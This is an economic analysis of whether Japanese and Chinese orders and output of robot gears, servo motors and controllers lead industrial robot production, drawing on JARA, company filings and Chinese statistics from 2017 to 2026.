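Gear orders reached their low in January to March 2019 and robot shipments in April to June, but the recovery in gear orders that followed was misleading. In January to March 2020, orders at Harmonic Drive Systems were 95% higher than a year earlier, mainly because customers had used up some of their stocks. In July to September 2020 they were up 66%, while robot shipments were down 12.4%, according to JARA's *Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Application* (2020). The pandemic had intervened, but most of the increase in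 gear orders was a return from an abnormally low level.

Any lead at the peak of the second boom cannot be measured in quarters from the figures. During the slump that followed, gear customers kept holding back orders in the year to March 2024, according to Harmonic Drive Systems' *2023年度 株主通信* (2024). Robot orders began to rise at the end of the slump, in July to September 2024, when production was still 12.7% lower than a year earlier (JARA, 2024). If gear orders recovered before robot orders, they probably did so by no more than a quarter or two. JARA has recorded rising robot production since early 2025, so robot orders alone gave two quarters' notice of the upturn.

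Publication delays matter as much as these physical leads. On 18 October 2018, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2018) forecast that robot sales would grow by an average of 14% a year to 2021. The same day, Harmonic Drive Systems' *第 2 四半期受注高・売上高実績（単体）について* (2018) reported that quarterly orders had fallen 58% from a year earlier. The IFR's preliminary count, released in April 2019, put 2018 growth at only 1%. The first sharp fall in gear orders had been public since 13 July 2018, nine months earlier.

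Much of this advantage over other quarterly figures has since disappeared. In 2018 the gear figures for April to June came out 13 days after the quarter ended. Harmonic Drive Systems then decided to publish them with its earnings, and its *第1四半期受注高・売上高実績（単体）について* (2019) appeared on 9 August, after 40 days. JARA released its most recent robot figures after 22 days, and with delays like these, a robot count appears more than two weeks before the gear orders for the same quarter. In 2022 Harmonic Drive Systems also moved the parent-company series from its stock exchange announcements to its website.

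### Waiting lists, new factories and cancelled orders

Customers' waiting times for gears explain much of what happened during the first boom. The company reported a backlog of ¥8.0 billion at the end of March 2019. Working backwards from that figure, adding each quarter's sales and known cancellations and subtracting its orders, gives a backlog of about ¥40 billion at the end of March 2018. That backlog would have taken eleven months to deliver at the January–March 2018 sales rate. The same calculation gives about two months at the end of 2016.

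A longer wait makes customers order more even if they use no more gears. A robot maker that uses 1,000 gears a month needs 2,000 on order when the wait is two months and 11,000 when it is eleven. If the wait lengthens by those nine months over fifteen months, as it did from the end of 2016 to March 2018, the robot maker has to order 9,000 extra gears, which raises its orders to 1,600 a month. If the wait then returns to two months within a year, it can order 9,000 fewer gears, or just 250 a month. Its orders fall 84%, almost exactly as much as Harmonic Drive Systems' orders did, while its robot output stays the same. Orders can therefore collapse this much without any fall in robot production, though the example does not prove that nothing else happened, because the waits are themselves calculated from the orders.

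Harmonic Drive Systems gave a similar account. From mid-2018 it estimated that customers and agents who had placed long-dated orders the year before were cutting back because of current demand, their stocks, their outstanding orders and the company's shorter delivery times. The company spent ¥8.4 billion on plant and equipment in April to September 2018, nearly four times as much as in the same months of 2017. According to the company, the value of its plant and other tangible assets rose 52% between March and December 2018, while quarterly orders fell by more than 75%.

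New capacity helped end the boom that had prompted it. Deliveries sped up, so customers no longer needed to order a year ahead, and their orders fell below the number of reducers they were using. The expansion did raise output quickly, with quarterly sales doubling between late 2016 and late 2018. But that is growth of about 1.41-fold a year, far below the 2.2-fold that even the low end of Denain and Rivière's surge scenario requires.

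Cancellations were only a small part of the correction. Customers cancelled ¥4.3 billion of earlier orders in April to September 2018 and another ¥1.2 billion in January to June 2019, together about 8% of the ¥67.6 billion ordered in the year to March 2018. They accepted most of the gears they had ordered and then stopped ordering. Customers were still holding back orders to reduce their stocks in April to September 2020, according to Harmonic Drive Systems' *2020年度 中間期株主通信* (2020), more than two years after the peak.

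It is less clear how many customers had ordered the same gears from several suppliers. Harmonic Drive Systems described advance orders, not duplicate ones. But a shortage gives customers a reason to try a second supplier, and the Japanese motor maker Nidec was expanding, with a dedicated reducer factory that opened in Nagano in April 2018. About a year later, Nidec (2019) wrote that orders were arriving faster than it could fill them, and that it planned to raise output to 200,000 reducers a month. Nidec saw this as a sign of a sharp rise in global demand, although Harmonic Drive Systems, its much larger rival, was then receiving the fewest orders of the cycle. Some business had probably moved from Harmonic Drive Systems to Nidec, so an indicator would have overstated market demand if it were based on Nidec alone and understated it if it were based on Harmonic Drive Systems alone.

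The second boom followed much the same course. In April to December 2021, Harmonic Drive Systems' orders exceeded its sales by ¥29.5 billion, enough to add about eight months to the waiting list. In its shareholder letter for the following year, the company acknowledged that orders had suffered in reaction to this advance buying. Business was still weak in April to September 2023, which the company's *2023年度 中間期株主通信* (2023) attributed partly to low investment in semiconductors and in electronics in China.

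### The bullwhip effect

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives four reasons why orders vary more than the demand behind them. Buyers revise their forecasts when their own sales change, order in batches, and stock up when prices are low. They also order more than they need when they expect a supplier to ration a scarce product, then cancel later. The reducer booms fit the first reason well. Cancellations were modest, which suggests that ordering extra and cancelling later played a smaller part.

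Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much forecasting alone contributes. Applied to gears, their model has a robot maker that waits L months for delivery and forecasts its needs from its average use over the past p months. It keeps enough gears in stock and on order to cover L months of forecast use. Every month it replaces the gears it has just used and adjusts for any change in the forecast. The average changes by the difference between the newest month and the one that drops out, divided by p, so the order is

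order = latest use + (L/p) × (latest use − use p months earlier)

If use varies randomly from month to month, the variance of orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of use. Changes in safety stock can only add to this, which gives the bound

variance of orders ≥ (1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²) × variance of use

With a six-month wait and a twelve-month average, the variance of orders is 2.5 times the variance of use. The typical swing is the square root of the variance, so orders swing about 1.6 times as much as use. The variance factor is lower when high months tend to follow high months, at about 2.1 for a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring months. It is higher when several firms in a chain each forecast from the orders they receive. If the robot maker buys from the gear maker through an agent, and both buyers follow the rule with the same wait and average, applying the order equation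 twice gives a factor of about 7.4.

In the first boom, gear orders fell three and a half times as far in percentage terms as robot shipments. The formula does not explain all of that difference because it assumes a fixed wait. It gives a variance factor of 1.4 for a two-month wait and 4.5 for an eleven-month wait, but the change from one wait to the other causes additional swings like those in the example above.

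The order equation also explains why gear orders can turn early. With a six-month wait and a twelve-month average, a robot maker orders what it has just used plus half the increase in its use over the past year. When that increase shrinks, orders can start to fall while use is still rising. If use follows a smooth four-year cycle, orders peak roughly two months before use does and swing 1.6 times as much. With a twelve-month wait, they peak about three months before and swing 2.2 times as much. Under this rule, the lead and the larger swing grow together because both come from the robot maker's response to growth. Removing the part of orders that depends on growth would correct the swing but also remove the lead.

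### Reading the 2017 orders at the time

Gear orders doubled about every six months between July–September 2016 and April–June 2017, and again between the summers of 2020 and 2021. This is as fast as Denain and Rivière's estimate for humanoid output today, and faster than the one-year doubling time that Forethought suggests for the first self-replicating robots. An alarm set to trigger when gear orders double in less than six months would have come close to triggering, and one set at a year would have triggered in both booms.

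Neither boom led to a lasting acceleration in robot sales. IFR counted 381,000 robot sales in 2017, and factories installed somewhat more than 600,000 robots in 2025, growth of about 6% a year. If the 30% growth of 2017 had continued, the 2025 figure would have been about 3.1 million. Sales had already more than doubled in the five years to 2017, so the 2017–2018 boom came near the end of a period of rapid growth.

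The orders did reflect growth in demand for the parent company's gears, but they overstated it. In the three years to March 2020, which include both the boom and the slump, the company's sales averaged ¥36.0 billion a year, about a third more than in the year before the boom. The ¥67.6 billion of orders in a single year exceeded that average by almost 90%.

Several warning signs were public while orders were still high. Orders exceeded sales, and anyone could have added up the quarterly difference to see the backlog growing, but a true acceleration in demand would also have produced a large backlog. Export orders gave a more specific warning, peaking at about ¥6.0 billion in April to June 2017 and falling to ¥3.9 billion by January to March 2018, when total orders reached their record. Harmonic Drive Systems reported lower orders than a year earlier from South Korea, Europe, China and Taiwan.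 But exports made up only about a fifth of total orders, and they captured only part of foreign demand, because Japanese robot makers buy their gears at home and ship most of their robots abroad. In June 2018 the company also warned shareholders, in its *2017年度 株主通信* (2018), of possible weak demand from makers of flat-panel equipment.

Orders for machine tools, another common measure of factory investment, gave no early warning of the fall. Gear orders nearly halved in the quarter that ended in June 2018, but the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, or JMTBA (2018), did not record a year-on-year drop in foreign machine-tool orders until August. That drop was the first in 21 months, and orders from Asia fell 20.9%. JMTBA reported that the decline in orders from Asia had reached 49.9% by November. This confirmed that factories in the region were cutting investment.

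The most informative comparison was with finished robots, whose shipments barely grew after gear orders jumped in early 2017. JARA members shipped between 52,000 and 57,000 robots in every quarter from April 2017 to June 2018. If gear orders lead robot shipments by about a quarter, shipments should have jumped by the end of 2017. A gear shortage is an unlikely explanation because gear sales were rising quickly. In April to June 2018 they were 47% higher than a year earlier, while robot shipments were 3% higher. Some of the extra gears went into chip-making equipment and other machines, some went to robot makers outside the association, and many must have gone into stock.

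This check takes time. In January to March 2018, robot shipments were still 21% higher than a year earlier, according to JARA, so it was reasonable to believe that they were catching up with gear orders. The mismatch became obvious only with the next quarter's figures, when gear orders were already falling. That fall gave several months' notice of a downturn, which an investor or robot maker could still have used. But anyone looking for a lasting acceleration would have had to wait for the robot shipment figures, so seeing the gear orders first would have helped little.

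## Japanese orders for reducers, servo motors, controllers and robots in 2025 and 2026

Japanese companies report orders for both robots and the parts inside them, and both have climbed steeply since 2025, which allows a direct comparison. Parts orders are useful as an early warning only if they turn before robot orders, not just before robot output.

### Robot orders against robot output

JARA's members took orders for 67,003 machines in July to September 2026, produced 51,414 and shipped 50,403. The book-to-bill ratio, which is orders divided by shipments, was 1.33, up from 1.03 in July to September 2025 and 1.14 in April to June 2026, when members took 57,695 orders and shipped 50,768 machines. Orders rose 16% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while production and shipments hardly changed. If customers cancelled nothing, the backlog grew by 16,600 machines in the third quarter,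 or about one month's shipments.

By JARA's count, robot orders had by then risen year on year for nine quarters in a row and unit production for seven, so orders began rising two quarters before production. Measured in yen, the lead was only one quarter.

The totals mix two very different kinds of machine, however. JARA's "manipulating robots" are jointed arms and similar machines, the kind most people would call industrial robots. It also counts mounters, which place electronic components on circuit boards, together with related insertion and inspection machines. Mounting machines were about a tenth of the units shipped in July to September 2026, but the mounter class made up 45% of the value. An exported mounting machine cost about ¥20 million on average and any other exported machine about ¥3 million. (Total exports were worth ¥216.5 billion according to JARA's tables. Its press release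 mistakenly repeats the number of exported machines, 41,226, where the value should be.)

JARA publishes separate yen figures for manipulating robots and mounters. Orders for manipulating robots first rose year on year in July to September 2024, and their production and shipments followed in January to March 2025, so the two-quarter lead holds for them. Mounter orders and production both turned up in April to June 2024, with no lead. Mounters are the reason total production turned up a quarter sooner in yen than in units.

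JARA reported record values for orders, production and shipments, but the production record came from mounters. Members produced ¥132.7 billion of manipulating robots in July to September 2026, 13% less than in January to March 2023.

Robot orders have predicted the direction of output better than its size. In January to March 2026, orders for manipulating robots were 33% higher than a year earlier, but two quarters later production was up only 9.5%. Over the nine quarters of rising orders, members' orders for these robots exceeded their shipments by about ¥92 billion, equal to two months of current shipments. Of that excess, 70% built up after March 2026.

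Production may be responding slowly because customers are ordering for later delivery or because robot makers are waiting for particular parts. *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook* (Chiang, 2026) names supply bottlenecks as one of the pressures on profits at Fanuc, one of the largest Japanese robot makers. A general lack of factory space is an unlikely cause, because the industry made more robots in early 2023. If the two-quarter lead holds, the jump in orders in July to September should raise production by January to March 2027. If production stays flat, the orders will look more like the advance buying of 2017 and 2021.

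### Gear orders turned later than robot orders

Harmonic Drive Systems is again the most useful parts maker for comparison because it reports orders, sales and backlog. The table shows figures for the whole group, including actuators and other motorised products, which make up just under a quarter of sales. The 2025 figures come from Quartr's *Harmonic Drive Systems (6324) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025) and from Envalith, a site that summarises Japanese company accounts. The 2026 figures come from *ハーモニック株はなぜ下がる？* (2026), published by the business site KIJIKUL. Figures for the year before are calculated from the growth rates in these sources.

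| Half-year | Orders (¥ billion) | Sales (¥ billion) | Orders ÷ sales | Backlog at the end (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Sep 2024 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 0.97 | 22.2 |
| Oct 2024–Mar 2025 | 27.2 | 29.1 | 0.94 | 19.3 |
| Apr–Sep 2025 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 1.06 | 20.5 |
| Oct 2025–Mar 2026 | 32.1 | 31.7 | 1.01 | 21.9 |
| Apr–Sep 2026 | 50.4 | 36.1 | 1.39 | about 36 |

The last backlog is estimated as the March backlog plus six months of orders, minus six months of sales. It would take five to six months to deliver at the July–September rate, compared with just under four months for the March backlog. At the height of the first boom, the parent company's backlog was about eleven months.

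A quarterly comparison shows when each series changed direction. Figures are in billions of yen, and the first two gear figures are both the half-year average.

| Quarter | Robot orders | Robot production | Mounter orders | Gear orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 104.2 | 104.4 | 65.6 | 12.9 |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 106.9 | 101.6 | 59.3 | 12.9 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 115.5 | 104.7 | 84.4 | 12.9 |
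| Jan–Mar 2025 | 116.5 | 119.2 | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 124.0 | 115.8 | 90.6 | 15.5 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 125.7 | 121.2 | 87.0 | 14.0 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 139.9 | 130.3 | 122.3 | 14.5 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 154.8 | 139.7 | 130.6 | 17.6 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 146.8 | 124.1 | 155.1 | 24.1 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 177.9 | 132.7 | 136.2 | 26.3 |

Robot orders rose 11% between April–June and October–December 2024, while gear orders were flat. Gear orders began to rise in January–March 2025, the same quarter as robot production and two quarters after robot orders turned up year on year. The rise was slow, and Harmonic Drive Systems called the recovery in orders "gradual" in its report on April–September 2025 and again three months later.

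The group accounts make gear orders look somewhat later than they were. The foreign subsidiaries, which bring in more than half of sales, close their books in December, so the group's April–June figures include their January–March business. Shifting the entire gear series one quarter earlier would put its upturn in October–December 2024, still after the upturn in robot orders and only one quarter before the upturn in robot production.

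Gear orders most likely came late because robot makers were using up their inventories first. In November 2025 the company's management told investors that robot makers had finished running down their inventories after almost three years, according to Investing.com's *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). Robot makers could therefore raise production before they ordered more gears. Once the surplus was gone, their orders had to catch up with production, and would exceed it if they also wanted to rebuild their inventories. The gear series was therefore least informative at the start of the upturn, when an early signal would have been most useful.

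From April to December 2025, reducer and robot orders grew at about the same rate. Harmonic Drive Systems' *Consolidated Financial Results for the Nine Months Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) reports that reducer orders rose 22% in its Japanese segment, which also serves South Korea and Taiwan. Orders for manipulating robots rose 19% over the same nine months. Customers cancelled less than 1% of the Harmonic Drive group's orders in that period, but cancellations in the first boom came only after orders had peaked.

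The same filing shows a 35% fall in reducer orders at the company's Chinese segment. JARA members' exports to China, however, rose 35% in value in 2025. Mounters probably made up a good part of those exports, and Chinese robot makers can now buy gears at home. Even so, using this company's Chinese orders to measure Chinese automation would have given the wrong direction.

### Did gear orders lead the acceleration of 2026?

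Gear orders have a better claim to have led in 2026. They were 56% higher in April to June than a year earlier, when orders for manipulating robots were up only 18%. In July to September, growth in robot orders jumped to 42%. The company had published its April–June orders on 7 August, eleven weeks before JARA published the robot orders for July to September. (A weaker yen, which inflates the value of foreign orders, accounts for perhaps five percentage points of the 56%.)

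The lead disappears when the comparison includes only gears for industrial robots. Harmonic Drive Systems' orders for these gears rose 26% in April to June. Combining the company's breakdown of orders by use with KIJIKUL's half-year growth rate gives a rise of about 51% in July to September. Orders for robot gears and orders for robots therefore accelerated in the same quarter. Most of the earlier jump came from customers outside the robot industry. Industrial robots accounted for only ¥1.3 billion of the ¥8.6 billion increase in quarterly gear orders.

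The breakdown would not have helped much in practice either, because the company published its half-year results on 11 November, after JARA had released the July to September robot orders on 22 October.

Gear orders for industrial robots grew a little faster than robot orders in both quarters, and in July to September they grew about five times as fast as robot production. Some of those gears are for robots that customers have already ordered, and some are probably to refill stocks. The total doesn't separate the two, so a 51% rise in gear orders doesn't mean robot output will rise by 51%.

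### RV reducers, servo motors and controllers

Nabtesco has about 60% of the world market for the RV reducers used in medium and large robots, according to Morningstar's *Nabtesco Corp Analysis*. In January to March 2026, the segment that makes them took orders worth ¥22.8 billion, 26% more than a year earlier, according to Envalith's *Component Solutions*. The segment's sales rose 28% to ¥22.3 billion, and its backlog rose 29%. The upturn had begun by early 2026 at the latest, when robot production had already been rising for a year. But sales had grown as quickly as orders, and the book-to-bill ratio was only 1.02.

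Nabtesco's group orders made its position in robotics look stronger than it was. Quartr's *Nabtesco (6268) Q2 2026 earnings summary* reports that group orders grew 33% in January to June, but that figure covers everything the company sells, including transport equipment. Kangyuxiao Li's Morningstar note of 16 November is headed "Flat Reducer Orders Point to Gradual Recovery". Robot orders were meanwhile growing at their fastest rate of the upturn.

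The kinds of robot sold may partly explain this. JARA members shipped 2.5% more welding robots in July to September than a year earlier and 12% fewer robots for loading and unloading machines. Both jobs often require the larger arms that use RV reducers. The evidence is mixed, because shipments for materials handling rose 29%. Still, a boom concentrated in small robots could sharply increase orders at Harmonic Drive Systems while barely changing Nabtesco's, which is a reason to follow both gear types.

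Yaskawa, which makes servo motors and drives as well as robots, reported that its orders in March to May 2026 were 29% higher than a year earlier and 8% higher than in the previous quarter (Yaskawa Electric, 2026). These rates imply that most of the rise had happened by February, because orders in December to February were already about 19% above their level in March to May 2025.

Yaskawa's sales showed a noticeable upturn about a year after robot production began to rise. They grew only 0.4% in March to November 2025, according to Yaskawa Electric's *2025年度 3-11月期 業績概要* (2026), partly because filling old orders had raised sales in the same months of 2024. In March to May 2026 they grew 10.6%.

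Fanuc, which makes robots as well as controllers and servo motors for machine tools, received a record ¥281.9 billion in orders in April to June 2026, up 37%, according to Chiang. All JARA members together received ¥146.8 billion in orders for manipulating robots that quarter. Even if Fanuc had received all of those, nearly half of its orders would have been for other products or outside JARA's survey. The record is therefore good evidence of a boom in factory equipment but weak evidence of a boom in robots.

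The company-wide order totals at Yaskawa and Fanuc also combine finished robots with parts. An early rise in either total could come from robot orders, so it would not show that orders for servo motors or controllers rose first. Testing whether servo motors lead would require separate order figures for them. Both totals confirm an upturn that JARA's robot orders had shown since 2024.

### Circuit boards and chip factories

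JARA credits AI-related investment, worldwide demand for automation and government policy with supporting the market. Yaskawa attributes its higher orders to chip and data-centre customers. Neither gives the share of orders that comes from AI-related investment, but JARA's figures allow a rough estimate.

Members took orders worth ¥1,204 billion in the four quarters to September 2026, ¥480 billion more than in 2024. Orders for mounters more than doubled and made up 59% of the increase. Orders for manipulating robots rose 46% and made up the other 41%. Mounters build circuit boards for phones, cars and household appliances as well as AI servers, so not all of this growth comes from AI.

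Some manipulating robots work in chip factories. Shipments of clean-room robots, most of which handle semiconductors, rose 43% in value in July to September, from ¥17.2 billion to ¥24.7 billion. That increase of ¥7.4 billion compares with ¥9.3 billion for all manipulating robots. Annualized, it adds about ¥30 billion to the growth that could be linked to AI hardware, bringing the total to about 65% of the rise in orders. If between half and all of this demand came from AI hardware, AI would account for roughly a third to two-thirds of the rise in JARA's order value. The lower limit assumes a share of half because the data don't identify mounter makers' customers.

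Growth in robot shipments looks much slower without mounting machines and clean-room robots. JARA members shipped 38,776 other machines in July to September 2026, 0.7% more than a year earlier. Growth was 11.5% in the previous quarter and about 6% over the two quarters combined. JARA breaks down shipments, but not orders, by use, so the customers behind the 42% rise in robot orders can't be identified from its data until the robots ship.

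Domestic demand also grew faster in electronics than in carmaking. Makers of electrical and electronic equipment took 29% more machines than a year earlier. Carmakers and their suppliers took 16% more, their first increase in seven quarters, which JARA attributes to a weak comparison period.

Harmonic Drive Systems' half-year orders rose by ¥20.9 billion from 2025 to 2026, and the growth rates KIJIKUL reports for each use allow us to break down that increase by use.

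| Use | Increase in orders, Apr–Sep 2026 (¥ billion) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | 6.3 | 30% |
| Industrial robots | 3.7 | 18% |
| AI and humanoid robots | 0.4 | 2% |
| All other uses | 10.5 | 50% |

Gear orders for chip-making equipment grew 147%, against 39% for industrial robots. Other uses include machine tools, medical equipment, aerospace and cars, and some of the machine tools may make parts for data centres. Counting chip equipment alone, AI hardware accounts for up to 30% of the growth in gear orders. Industrial robots and humanoids together account for 20%, so four-fifths of the 71% rise in total orders did not come from robot demand.

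Investment in AI chips and servers raises demand for reducers, servo motors and mounters even if nobody builds an additional humanoid or factory arm. AI progress and parts orders could therefore rise together for years even without the feedback loop that Forethought describes.

### Humanoid orders remain small

Harmonic Drive Systems is unusual in reporting a separate line for AI and humanoid robots. In November 2025, according to Investing.com, management expected humanoid orders of ¥2.5 billion in the year to March 2026, about 4% of that year's sales. The company had more than 15 potential customers and thought these orders could double or triple the following year, as American clients ordered parts for prototypes.

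Growth has been slower so far. KIJIKUL reports orders of about ¥1.5 billion for AI and humanoid robots in April to September 2026, up 31%, and sales of about ¥1.2 billion. That is 3% of the company's total in both cases. To double the ¥2.5 billion expected for the previous year, the company would need ¥3.5 billion of such orders in the second half. (The growth rate implies about ¥1.15 billion of orders in April to September 2025, less than the ¥1.3 billion that Investing.com gives for July to September alone, so the two sources probably define the category differently.)

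Laifual's prospectus implies a price of about ¥40,000 per gear for Japanese gears sold in China. At that price, ¥1.5 billion would buy about 37,500 gears, enough for about 3,100 humanoids with twelve gears each. The real number is probably lower because prototype parts and complete actuators cost more. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so most humanoids must be using gears from elsewhere or other kinds of gear.

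Humanoid orders could still become a much clearer signal than total orders. A rise from ¥1.5 billion to ¥6 billion in half a year would quadruple humanoid orders but raise total orders by only 9%, which might pass for normal variation. The company has begun to receive orders for a large mass-production project but expects full-scale production only between 2028 and 2030, according to KIJIKUL. It plans to launch a gear unit designed for humanoids in March 2027 and an actuator in December 2027. A surge in humanoid orders before then would be earlier than the company expects.

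Prototype orders should be counted separately because a customer testing five designs might buy several sets of gears for each, then choose a competitor's product or a different type of gear for mass production. Repeat orders from the same customer would be better evidence of rising production than a longer list of potential customers.

### Share prices moved the other way

In 2026, a supplier's share price would have been a poor substitute for its order figures, even though investors can see the price every trading day, months before the next orders are published. Shares in Harmonic Drive Systems fell 59%, from a high of ¥9,150 on 6 July to ¥3,722 on 20 November. Yet the company's orders for April to September were a record for the first half of a financial year, and it raised its forecast of annual operating profit from ¥6.2 billion in May to ¥8.5 billion in August and ¥10.2 billion in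 November.

A share price equals expected earnings per share multiplied by what investors will pay for each yen of those earnings. In July the company's own forecast was ¥47.54 per share, so the price was about 192 times forecast earnings. By 20 November the forecast had risen to ¥76.05 and the multiple had dropped to 49. Forecast earnings went up 60% while the multiple fell 75%:

1.60 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41

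That leaves 41% of the July price. The change in what investors would pay for future growth overwhelmed the improvement in the business.

Expectations about humanoids can also move the share price far more than humanoid orders affect sales. When management spoke more optimistically about those orders in November 2025, the shares closed 8.2% higher that day, although humanoids made up only about 4% of the business. The company has since found that AI robots are being adopted more slowly than it had assumed. KIJIKUL suggests that investors may have been scaling back earlier hopes when the shares fell, but does not present this as a confirmed cause.

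The wider market also makes the signal harder to read. Nabtesco shares lost 8.0% on 6 November 2026, when Japan's Nikkei index fell 6.0% as investors sold AI and chip stocks, according to KIJIKUL's *ナブテスコ株は高値から約4割安！「フィジカルAI」本命でも買われない理由* (2026). The shares then stood 39% below their May high, even though operating profit had risen 72% in the first half of the year. A reducer maker's shares can therefore fall because investors have doubts about data centres, prefer other stocks or become less willing to take risks, even when demand for its reducers has not changed.

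Gear orders collapsed soon after their peaks in 2018 and 2021. If they collapse again in 2027, the July 2026 high in share prices will look like an early warning. Share prices would then be a forecast of orders rather than a measure of them, and judging their reliability would require counting their false alarms, as with any other indicator.

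## China's monthly output figures for reducers and robots

China's output of robot reducers rose 73.3% year on year in January to April 2026, while its output of industrial robots rose only 25.7%, according to official data reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). If reducer output leads robot output, a gap this wide should mean that robot output is about to grow faster.

China's National Bureau of Statistics released both growth rates on the same day, less than three weeks after the end of April. Since reducer figures come out no earlier than robot figures in China, they can be a leading indicator only if reducer output itself changes before robot output.

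### What the bureau counts

China's National Bureau of Statistics surveys industrial firms every month if their main business brings in at least 20 million yuan a year, according to the notes in its *Industrial Production Operation in April 2026* (2026). At the roughly 570 yuan that Laifual charged per strain wave gear in 2025, a gear maker would have to sell about 35,000 gears a year to be included, so the survey misses growth at start-ups that make only a few thousand. Firms do not report for January, so each year starts with a combined figure for January and February.

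The set of firms covered by China's National Bureau of Statistics changes every year, so the bureau calculates growth on a comparable basis, comparing this year's output with last year's from as nearly as possible the same firms. The resulting rate can differ a lot from the one calculated from published totals. Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* gives output of 556,000 industrial robots for 2024, and the bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* gives 773,074 for 2025. Those totals imply growth of 39%, but the official rate is 28.0%. That rate implies a comparable 2024 total of about 604,000 robots, 48,000 more than the published one.

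The monthly tables list industrial robots and service robots separately but define neither. The industrial line almost certainly includes machines that IFR leaves out, since China's output exceeds IFR's count for the whole world. For 2024, IFR's *中国工厂机器人数量突破 200 万台，创世界纪录* (2025) puts installations in China at 295,000, little more than half of official output. Some of the extra machines may be simple ones with two or three joints. If so, six reducers per robot is too high an average for the Chinese count.

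Humanoids may be counted as industrial robots, as service robots, or as neither. China produced 10.3 million service robots in the first half of 2026, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* (2026). Most of these were probably cheap household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. Twenty thousand humanoids would be about 0.2% of the total.

Robot reducer output is even harder to determine, because the bureau's quoted figures are growth rates without unit counts. They also do not show whether the category includes the planetary gears in robot legs or gears that a robot maker cuts for its own use.

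### Three growth rates for reducers

Only three official growth rates for robot reducers are readily available, all for periods in 2026. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, gives 91.2% for January to March, CGTN gives 73.3% for January to April, and 央广网 gives 44.4% for January to September. The robot growth rates in the table come from the bureau's monthly releases and press briefings, including those in 新华网's *前7个月我国工业机器人产量同比增长28.5%* and *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (both 2026). The last column is the reducer growth factor divided by the robot growth factor, which for January to April is 1.733 ÷ 1.257 = 1.38.

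| Period in 2026 | Reducer output | Industrial robot output | Reducers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar | +91.2% | +33.2% | +44% |
| Jan–Apr | +73.3% | +25.7% | +38% |
| Jan–Jun | no figure | +28.0% | |
| Jan–Jul | no figure | +28.5% | |
| Jan–Sep | +44.4% | +29.1% | +12% |

The gaps in the reducer column are themselves a problem. The bureau tracks 626 industrial products, but its monthly table has only about three dozen lines, and none is for reducers. Readers see a reducer figure when a spokesperson or journalist chooses to quote one. In the bureau's June briefing (国家统计局, 2026), a spokesperson named memory chips and industrial robots, but not reducers, as AI-related products whose output had grown sharply.

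Quoting growth rates only when they are high makes growth look faster than it is. Suppose reducer growth varies randomly around 30% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and officials mention it only when it falls in the top third of its distribution. The top third of a normal distribution lies on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, so the quoted rates would average about 52%. During a slowdown, officials would quote no rate at all. The three quoted rates fall steeply, which is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind. But all three are well above the rate for robots, and they don't show what happened between April and September.

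### Did robots speed up afterwards?

Robot output growth slowed in the quarter after reducer output grew fastest. Robot output grew 33.2% in January to March, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in March 2026* (2026). Subtracting the cumulative totals gives growth of about 24% for April to June and 31% for July to September. If reducer output led robot output by one quarter, robot growth should have risen in the second quarter, after the 91.2% rise in reducers. Even two quarters after that rise, robot growth had only returned to roughly its first-quarter rate.

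Robot output grew at nearly the same rate in the first nine months of 2025 (29.8%, according to the South China Morning Post, 2025) and the same months of 2026 (29.1%). Single months vary far more. Growth was 14.7% in December 2025, about 39% in January and February 2026, and 15.1% in April. It reached 34.6% in August, according to 新华网's *8月份我国工业机器人产量同比增长34.6%* (2026), but was back to 26.0% in October, so August did not start the sustained acceleration that a reader of the reducer figures might have expected.

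The reducer figures do not show when output began to rise sharply. Output in January to April 2026 was 73.3% higher than a year earlier, but the increase could have come at any point in between, perhaps long before January 2026. If average monthly output in January to April 2025 is indexed at 100, it was 173 a year later. Had it stayed at 100 for the rest of 2025, the 44.4% growth rate for January to September 2026 would imply a monthly average of only 121 in May to September 2026. Monthly reducer output would then have fallen 30% from its January to April level, while monthly robot output rose 17%.

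A drop like that is hard to believe. If reducer output stayed at 173 through September 2026, it must already have been about 136 in May to September 2025. So unless the bureau later cut its early 2026 figures, much of the increase probably happened during 2025, before any of the three quoted rates. Robot growth slowed at the end of 2025, so the rise in reducers is hard to match with any later acceleration in robots. Reducers could still lead robots by more than half a year, but that would be longer than the lead of one or two quarters in the Japanese data.

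May-to-September growth in reducer output is uncertain for the same reason. It was 21% if monthly output was flat in 2025, and 24% if reducer output followed the same path through 2025 as robot output. Robot output grew about 32% in those months. For reducer growth to have kept up, reducer output would have to have risen by more than three-quarters between early and mid-2025.

### Humanoids and robot dogs

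Humanoids could explain only part of the 38% rise in reducers per industrial robot in January to April. Many humanoids may be left out of the industrial robot count, in which case their reducers would raise the ratio. Counts of Chinese humanoids differ, but 19,000 is a usable working figure for the first half of 2026. At 22 reducers each, as in Denain and Rivière's humanoid, they would need about 420,000 reducers. China made 537,689 industrial robots in the same half-year, which would need 3.2 million reducers at six per robot. Even if China had made no humanoids a year earlier, they would have raised the number of reducers per industrial robot by only 13%.

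To explain the whole gap in January to April under the same assumptions, China would have needed about 33,000 humanoids in four months.

China's quadrupeds probably use more reducers in total than its humanoids do. An industry ministry official said in July that quadrupeds developed in China had nearly 70% of world sales, according to 金羊网's *上半年工业和信息化持续向新向优发展* (2026). Seventy percent of the 81,000 quadrupeds that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025 is about 57,000. At twelve reducers each, they would need about 680,000, twice as many as the 15,200 humanoids that China shipped that year would need.

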